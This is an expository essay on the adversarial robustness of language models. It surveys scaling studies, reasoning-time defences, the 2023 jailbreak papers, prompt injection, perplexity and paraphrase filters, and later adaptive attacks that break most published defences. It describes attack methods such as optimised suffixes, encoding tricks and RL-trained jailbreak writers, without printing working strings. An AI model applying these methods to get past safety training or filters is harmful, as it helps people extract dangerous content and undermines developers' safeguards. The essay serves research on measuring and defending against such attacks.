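*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with between 7.6 million and about 14 billion weights. Most of the models had to sort text into two classes, such as spam and legitimate email. The main attack used the model's gradient to choose ten tokens (words or fragments of words) to add to the end of the text.

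Before adversarial training, larger networks were not reliably harder to fool. When the task was to judge film reviews, the attack fooled the smallest network almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. But on spam, a network with 6.7 billion weights was easier to fool than one with 124 million. When the task was to compare the lengths of two words, size made no visible difference.

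Adversarial training worked well at every size. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Larger networks needed fewer attacked examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more total compute, because each example took more to process. They were also better at resisting an attack they hadn't been trained on. When the added tokens came near the end of the text instead of at the very end, large networks kept most of their robustness and small ones lost much of it. When the tokens came at the beginning, no network resisted the attack reliably.

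Howe and colleagues then asked how much an attacker must spend to keep fooling the spam filter on 2% of messages as the defender spends more on adversarial training. For a network of a given size, the relationship is roughly

$$C_{\text{attack}} = k\,(C_{\text{defence}})^{s}$$

with *s* below 1 at every size they studied. If *s* were 0.5, a defender who spent 100 times as much would force the attacker to spend only 10 times as much. In this sense the attacker has the advantage, even though the network keeps getting more robust against an attack of fixed strength.

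But *k* tended to grow with the size of the network, so attackers needed more resources to overcome the same amount of defence in larger networks. If that continues, defenders who keep enlarging their networks could eventually gain the advantage. This is the best evidence so far that scale might favour the defender, but it is an extrapolation from simple classification tasks and a few attacks. A 2% failure rate is also a lenient standard, since it would be tolerable in a spam filter but too high for preventing catastrophes.

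### More time to think

Some recent language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and developers can let them reason for longer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (January 2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI studied two such models, o1-preview and o1-mini, and reported that longer reasoning improves robustness without any adversarial training for the tasks they tested.

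In a typical test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore any text between two markers. The attacker controlled that text and tried to make the model answer 42, or the correct answer plus one. One attack filled the space with many examples of the wrong behaviour. In another, a second language model rewrote the text after each failure, for up to 25 attempts. For a given amount of attacker effort, the success rate usually fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. Much the same happened when the researchers hid instructions in a web page the model was reading.

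Longer reasoning also tends to improve answers in general, so gaining robustness this way doesn't lower accuracy on clean inputs, whereas it usually does for image classifiers. Nobody had to tell the model what form an attack would take, either. These results are the best support for the hope that robustness can come with capability.

These results have important limits. In most of the tests where reasoning helped, the right behaviour was unambiguous. When the attacker instead looked for any wording that would draw out harmful information, it succeeded within a few attempts, however long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to unclear rules, since the model may be allowed to answer a question once its harmful purpose is removed. Attackers could also shorten the reasoning with a prompt designed to make the model think less, which worked on o1-mini but much less well on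 o1-preview.

Forty people then tried to make o1-preview break its content rules at five levels of reasoning. On average, they needed 11.0 attempts at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, and the three middle levels differed little from one another. Roughly doubling an attacker's work is useful, but Redwood achieved about the same gain with its injury filter. The tests on altered photographs are weaker evidence, because the attackers had designed the changes to fool other models.

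Holding the attacker's effort fixed also leaves open whether the attacker or the defender gains when both use more resources. More reasoning by the model lowered the success rate of a given attack, more effort by the attacker generally raised it again, and the study doesn't show which takes fewer resources.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found similar gains in smaller open models. When QwQ-32B was explicitly told to ignore planted instructions, it ignored about 35% of them with a limit of 100 reasoning tokens and about 75% with a limit of 16,000. For plainly harmful requests, longer reasoning made little difference.

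Wu and colleagues also checked the reasoning itself, which OpenAI's study had assumed attackers couldn't see. By this measure, longer reasoning was worse. For one model, the share of cases with nothing harmful in the reasoning fell from about 90% to under 20%. If each token has at least a small chance *p* of revealing a secret or following a planted instruction, the chance that this happens somewhere in *L* tokens is at least

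$$1-(1-p)^L$$

If *p* is one in 10,000, the probability is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. This often does no harm, because the final answer is still safe. It matters more when the attacker can read the reasoning, or when the system uses tools while still reasoning and so acts before it has finished checking itself.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) suggests that a model can use extra reasoning to apply its instructions to an attacked input only if the parts of that input resemble its training data. Adversarial training makes attacked inputs more familiar, so models that are already robust should gain the most from extra reasoning. In the paper's experiments on attacked images, less robust models also began to benefit when the attack was weaker. If this explanation is right, reasoning adds to the effect of adversarial training but can't replace it.

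The Go results support the same conclusion. KataGo's search is also extra computation before each move, and it protected the version that had been trained against attackers for nine rounds far better than it had protected the original. Search helps little when the network guiding it misjudges the positions it finds.

### A forecast from 2023

In 2023, Gleave and McLean personally estimated only a 20% chance that researchers would solve robustness before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that they would solve it afterwards, and a 35% chance that they never would. By their standard, a robust system only had to avoid catastrophes. An attacker could still trick it into giving away 10% more than it should in a trade, or temporarily divert most of its resources, as long as the damage didn't become permanent and the attacker eventually ran out of ways to exploit it.

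They thought the early solution could come either from a sudden insight or from steady progress alongside capability. The later studies of Go, images and language models contain no such insight. The failed repairs to KataGo count against the view that high skill and simple defences are enough for robustness, and the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen only a few points since 2023. The gains from longer reasoning are the clearest sign of the steady progress they hoped for. None of these experiments tests their standard directly, so the results can't show whether 20% was too high or too low.

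Robustness could also arrive too late. Gleave and McLean wrote that anyone who expected transformative AI within about a decade should doubt that robustness would come first, given how little progress researchers had made in the previous decade. Howe and colleagues' results raise a similar problem, because defenders may gain the advantage only with models much larger than those tested, and developers might build dangerous systems before reaching that size.

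## Did the 2023 attacks on chatbots prove the pessimists right?

By 2023, companies were offering chatbots trained to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. They called this training alignment, and it gave researchers a new way to test the old comparison with image classifiers. If the comparison held, the chatbots would behave well with ordinary users but fail when somebody searched hard enough for an input that broke them.

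People had been sharing handmade jailbreaks since ChatGPT came out. It was less clear whether a program could find them, as gradient search finds adversarial images.

### Too weak to settle the question

*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, June 2023) tested two existing automated attacks on open language models. Each attack could add 30 tokens to a conversation and succeeded if the model then produced a chosen toxic phrase. At best, the stronger attack worked 84% of the time on GPT-2, an old model without safety training, and 61% on Meta's LLaMA. On Vicuna, a version of LLaMA tuned to avoid such output, it worked only 8% of the time.

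Those numbers could reflect weak attacks as well as effective safety training, so the researchers tested the attacks on problems known to have solutions. By brute force, they found inputs that made GPT-2 produce a word it would otherwise produce about once in a million times. They then ran the attacks to see if they could find any input that did the same. The stronger attack succeeded in 11% of these tests, and in 31% when it could use ten times as much text. Since it failed most tests known to have a solution, its failure against a model can't show that the model has no weaknesses.

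Some chatbots also accept pictures, and the researchers could use the standard image attack on these. It succeeded every time on all four open models they tried, usually with small changes to a picture of random noise. These models convert pictures into the same kind of internal signal that they use for words, so the result showed that some signals would make them misbehave. The researchers conjectured that a better search would find text with the same effect, but they couldn't prove it because there might be no words that produce those signals.

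That September, the survey *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) overlooked the caution and cited the paper as evidence that aligned models can withstand a wide range of attacks. A better text attack had already appeared by then.

### One string, several chatbots

In July 2023, Zou, Wang, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues published an attack on chatbots in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. The attack combines gradients with trial and error to find a short string of text that, when added to a request, makes the model likely to begin its answer by agreeing. Most of the components already existed, and the researchers credit their success to how they combined them.

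A single string optimised on 25 harmful requests worked on 98 of 100 new ones against Vicuna and 84 of 100 against Meta's newer Llama 2. The team then took strings found using open models and tried them on commercial chatbots whose weights they had never seen. The table shows how often each chatbot complied with 388 harmful requests.

| Chatbot | No attack | Best short string | Several strings, tried in turn |
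|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 (Anthropic) | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 (Anthropic) | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The figures for PaLM 2 favour the attacker because the researchers checked eight answers to each request and counted the attack as a success if any of them complied.

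OpenAI's and Anthropic's newer models were harder to break than their older ones. Zou and colleagues admit that this counts somewhat against the idea that attacks will always succeed, but they give two reasons for caution. Vicuna's makers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, and attacks usually transfer better between models related this way, so the attack strings may have worked unusually well on GPT-3.5. Anthropic also seemed to screen messages on its website before Claude 2 saw them, and the team got past this screening in at least one case with some manual work.

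Zou and colleagues themselves compared their attacks to those on vision systems, which still work after a decade of research. The best defences for vision systems have such serious drawbacks, and stop so few kinds of attack, that companies almost never use them. The researchers wrote that if language models proved as hard to defend, developers should consider alternatives to repairing a model that can already produce harmful content.

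### Why the training fails

The same month, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) offered an explanation in *Jailbroken*, based mainly on jailbreaks that people can write by hand. They tested GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 on 32 harmful requests drawn from the two companies' own safety testing. Asked plainly, GPT-4 complied with one and Claude with none. But on each model, every request succeeded with at least one of the 28 jailbreaks they counted. They then tried their three best jailbreaks on 317 new requests, and at least one worked for 96% of the requests on GPT-4 and 99% on Claude.

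Wei and colleagues suggest two causes, which they call competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. Objectives compete because developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and somebody can word a request so that refusing conflicts with the other two aims. Generalisation is mismatched because a chatbot learns its abilities from a far wider range of text than its safety training covers, so it may understand a harmful request in a form it has never learned to refuse.

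GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, usually couldn't understand requests written in a particular encoding. GPT-4 could, and it complied with about a third of the harmful ones, so the more capable model had a weakness that the other lacked. Wei and colleagues argue that scale alone won't remove either cause, because competing objectives come from what training rewards, and a larger model has more abilities for safety training to cover. They think safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a simpler filter can't flag a message it can't read.

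Training against known attacks helped only with those attacks. Claude 1.3 seems to have been trained against harmful role play, and every role-play jailbreak failed on it, while other kinds of jailbreak succeeded. The evidence for both causes is indirect, though, because OpenAI and Anthropic hadn't published the details of their training.

Unlike the explanations proposed for images, this one doesn't involve faint patterns in the input or the geometry of high-dimensional space. It also gives little support to the argument that networks learn the wrong concepts. When Wei and colleagues asked GPT-4 to pick out the words that made a request undesirable, it could. The model seems to have learned a reasonable concept of a harmful request, but its responses didn't always reflect it.

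### What the pessimists could claim

The attacks still matched the predictions of people who had argued from image classifiers to alignment. They had expected training to produce good behaviour on ordinary inputs but failures under a determined search, and chatbots, a new kind of system, behaved that way. The conjecture that better text attacks would work proved correct within about a month. Attack strings found on one model also worked on others, as altered images do with classifiers.

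The chatbot experiments also avoid the objections to limits on pixel changes. Zou and colleagues point out that no added text should make it acceptable for a chatbot to give a harmful answer, so their test needs no limit on the size of the change. The targets were commercial products that some users were trying to break.

Greater capability hadn't solved the problem either. GPT-4 could do far more than a CIFAR-10 classifier, and its developers had put a lot of work into safety. This supports the claim that nobody can guarantee a learned system's behaviour on every input. Carlini and colleagues thought alignment techniques that ignore optimised inputs were unlikely to remove the risks, including the existential risk some alignment researchers fear from much more advanced models.

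### What the attacks leave out

The attacks came from users. As Quintin Pope had already pointed out about jailbreaks, the chatbot wasn't searching for inputs that would break its own values. Wei and colleagues make a related distinction between attacks on image classifiers, which cause mistakes, and jailbreaks, which get a model to use an ability it was trained to withhold. A chatbot that helps a user with a harmful aim is unsafe to offer to the public, but that doesn't mean it has harmful aims of its own.

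Prompt injection weakens this defence. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in something the model reads for its user, such as an email, and the model may follow them against the user's interests. The attacker is still a person outside the system, but the user did nothing wrong, and a model that can send messages or delete files can do the damage itself.

Refusing harmful requests is only one part of alignment. Zou and colleagues say in a footnote that they use "alignment" in this narrow sense, though they expect their results to apply to other aims, which remains to be shown. A system could refuse every dangerous question and still cheat on its tasks, and one that is easy to jailbreak could otherwise do what its users want. In many jailbreaks, the chatbot goes wrong by following instructions too readily. An optimist can say this shows that helpfulness generalised very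 well, while a pessimist can answer that ability and obedience generalised to new kinds of input but the safety training didn't.

Carlini answers the point about users by arguing, as he did for image classifiers, that a system that survives a strong attack won't fail by chance either. But a system that fails under attack may still rarely fail by chance. If a string has 20 tokens and each can be any of 100,000, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible strings, and an ordinary user will practically never type one that an attacker needed gradients to find. A high success rate for such an attack is therefore weak evidence of how often the model would fail without one.

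### Text is not like pictures

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested some simple defences against Zou and colleagues' attack that September. The attack strings usually look like gibberish, so one defence measures how surprising a text is to a language model:

$$\log(\text{perplexity}) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

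Here *n* is the number of tokens and *p* is the probability the model assigns to each token given the ones before it. The perplexity is 10 if every token has a probability of one in ten, and 1,000 if every token has a probability of one in a thousand. The researchers set the threshold just high enough to let through every plain request in their test set, and the filter blocked nearly every attack string.

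The researchers next gave the attacker full knowledge of the filter and had the attack search for strings that were both effective and natural. Attacks on images usually manage two goals like these easily, but this attack on text struggled. When the researchers pushed it hard enough for 20% of the strings to pass a stricter version of the filter, it worked about as rarely as asking plainly. Shorter strings worked 52% of the time, and 32% of them got past the filter. The filter's main drawback was that it also blocked about one in ten ordinary requests.

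In a second defence, another language model paraphrases each request before it reaches the chatbot. The table shows how often three open models complied with harmful requests.

| Model | No attack | Attack | Attack, then paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 5% | 79% | 5% |
| Guanaco | 31% | 96% | 33% |
| Alpaca | 95% | 96% | 88% |

Paraphrasing removed nearly all of the attack's effect on the first two models. Alpaca complied with almost everything even without the attack, so there was little to protect. Paraphrasing also lowered the quality of ordinary answers by roughly 10 to 15%. An attacker who knew the paraphrasing model's weights could make it repeat the attack string instead of rewording it.

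Adversarial training, the best defence for images, hardly helped, but the test wasn't fair because the researchers never trained on the attack itself. They added harmful requests written by people to a model's training data, and the attack still worked about 95% of the time. Training on the attack would have been slow, because finding one attack string could take hours on several processors, whereas an image attack needs only a few gradient steps.

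That difference in computation is the main reason to doubt that text models must prove as hard to defend as image models. Jain and colleagues estimate that Zou and colleagues' attack takes 100,000 to a million times as much computation as an attack on an image. They suggest judging defences by how much computation an attacker needs, and concentrating on attackers who don't know every part of the defence. They regard full robustness against attackers who do know every part as only an aspiration.

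They also warned that the advantage might be temporary. If researchers found a much better way to search through text, language models would be in the same position as image classifiers. A filter that looks for gibberish also can't catch jailbreaks written in fluent language, as many handmade ones are.

### Nine thousand papers

Carlini gave alignment researchers his interpretation of this history in a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* (Carlini, about 2024, dated from his remark about the four years since a 2020 paper). He described himself as a computer security person who knew less about alignment than almost anybody in the room, and as "the ghost of Christmas yet to come".

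He said his field had written over nine thousand papers in ten years and had made very limited progress on one small problem that any five-year-old can solve. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 had levelled off, though in 2020 it seemed on track to reach about 90% by the time of the talk. Weak testing also persisted. He showed a defence from that year's leading computer security conference whose accuracy went up when its designers attacked it. He reversed the attack's direction by changing one character in the code, and accuracy fell from 92% to 5%.

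He advised alignment researchers not to choose a problem that contains adversarial examples as a part, "because if it is, you're going to lose." He said there are many ways to avoid such problems, but left it to the researchers to find them. Greenblatt's plan of correcting a reward model with fresh feedback may be one, because it doesn't require the reward model to be right about every possible output.

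Carlini conceded that his field may have made its problem too hard by assuming an attacker with full access to the model. Critics of the standard test had made much the same point. His advice still holds, because he told researchers to look for tasks that never involve such an attacker.

He thought alignment researchers would mostly have a harder time than researchers in his own field. An image classifier succeeds if it gives the original label, but nobody has a formula that equals 1 whenever a model explains how to build a bomb and 0 otherwise. An automated attack needs a smooth version of that formula, so researchers use substitutes, such as how likely the model is to begin by agreeing. A model that passes this test may still answer when somebody asks differently.

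Adam Gleave asked whether text might be easier to defend than pictures. Carlini agreed that it might, because a picture can have a million values that vary continuously, while a message is perhaps a thousand words from a fixed vocabulary. He was more worried that nobody would be able to tell whether a defence for text worked. He could test a new defence for images within two days, but he didn't think anyone could do the same for a language model.

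### When nobody can keep score

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), including Carlini and Tramèr, develop this worry at greater length in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*. They warn that another decade of work may produce no meaningful progress.

One difficulty is measuring whether an attack succeeded. Researchers often have a second language model judge whether an answer is harmful. Many of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless. An attack may also fool the judge along with the chatbot, and so appear to have failed. In the extreme case, a defence that used the same judge to block answers would get a perfect score whatever it let through. People who aren't experts can also find it hard to tell whether bomb-making instructions would work.

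A defence can also appear safe by making a chatbot useless, since a chatbot that refuses everything never gives a harmful answer. Researchers can detect this problem in an image classifier by measuring its accuracy on unaltered images, but a chatbot has too many uses for any single number to measure how useful it is. Companies also change their models without announcing it, so two teams may test different systems under the same name.

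Rando and colleagues report some opposing views. One is that jailbreaks may be a simpler problem than adversarial images, because a classifier has to pick the right one of many labels in each case, while a chatbot only has to avoid certain answers whatever the context. Christiano had made much the same point about avoiding catastrophe. Another view is that research looks messier because it now deals with real threats instead of toy problems. Rando and colleagues accept that it is worthwhile to show that a real product can cause clear harm, even without an exact definition of harm. For scientific progress, they recommend small, well-defined problems, and they say that if researchers can't solve those, there is little hope of solving the vaguer ones.

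Measurement problems affect both sides of the debate over whether the attacks vindicated the pessimists. A low attack success rate may reflect a weak attack or a judge that misses harmful answers, and a high one may count many answers that would not help anyone do harm. It is therefore hard to tell from published scores alone whether chatbots have become more robust since 2023.

### Twelve more defences

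In October 2025, a team with members from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attacked twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates above 90% against most of them, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. The image defences of 2017 to 2020 had failed in the same way, and several of the same people had tested them.

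Two of the defences try to keep a model focused on its user's request while it reads text from elsewhere. Known attacks from a fixed collection succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but when the team adapted its attack to each defence, it succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. The team also held an online contest in which more than 500 participants found 265 successful attacks on one of these defences and 178 on the other. A third defence adds optimised text to the prompt to prevent harmful answers, and two automated attacks beat it 96% and 98% of the time.

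Nasr and colleagues think the testing of language model defences had become worse than the testing of image model defences was a decade earlier. Many designers reused old lists of jailbreaks, and passing such a test shows only that a defence stops attacks written for something else. Image researchers could use a gradient search, which took little compute and found errors better than any person could. For language models, skilled people still often do better than programs, so a convincing test takes a lot of skilled work.

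The weakness of gradient search on text, which Jain and colleagues had found in 2023, therefore didn't protect these defences, because attackers used other methods, including human ingenuity. But the team tested each defence on its own, with plenty of computing power, and says that it wasn't trying to measure how hard any of them was to break. Its results don't show what happens when a company combines several safeguards and watches for people trying to defeat them.

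### Does it help if attacks cost more?

Companies increasingly combine safeguards. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, introduced in 2025, are separate models that screen what users send and what the chatbot writes. An attacker has to get a harmful request past the first screen, get the chatbot to answer it, and get the answer past the second screen.

Layering defenses helps less when the layers fail on the same inputs. Suppose each of three layers stops 99% of attacks. If their failures are independent, one attack in a million gets through. If all three miss the same 1%, one in a hundred gets through, and the extra layers add nothing. An attacker who studies the whole system will look for inputs that all three miss, so a skilled attacker's success rate is probably well above one in a million.

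Making attacks harder still helps against misuse. Many people will give up, and the company will have more chances to notice and ban those who keep trying. Attackers can reduce the work per person by sharing what they find. Jain and colleagues put the computation needed for Zou and colleagues' attack at 513,000 runs of a model, or about 513 runs each if a thousand people reuse the resulting string. But companies can block a string once it becomes public, and attackers then have to find another.

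Nasr and colleagues explain when the computation an attack requires is enough to make a system secure. Cryptography relies on attacks requiring more computation than current technology can deliver. A defence that a cluster of processors can break in a day falls far short of that standard. Making attacks require more computation therefore doesn't answer pessimists who want a guarantee. It may satisfy people who think a low probability of failure is enough, provided that a single failure isn't catastrophic.

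It is an even weaker reply to the argument that a system in training acts like an attacker on its own reward model. Bans and secrecy don't apply there, and nobody has to decide that the search is worth the effort, because training already carries it out. One of the successful attacks in 2025 worked in nearly the same way. Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write jailbreaks, scoring it on the target's responses, and it beat the optimised-prompt defence 98% of the time. They rewarded the model for breaking a safeguard, which no developer would do on purpose. But its success makes it harder to argue that reinforcement learning searches text too poorly to find a learned system's mistakes.
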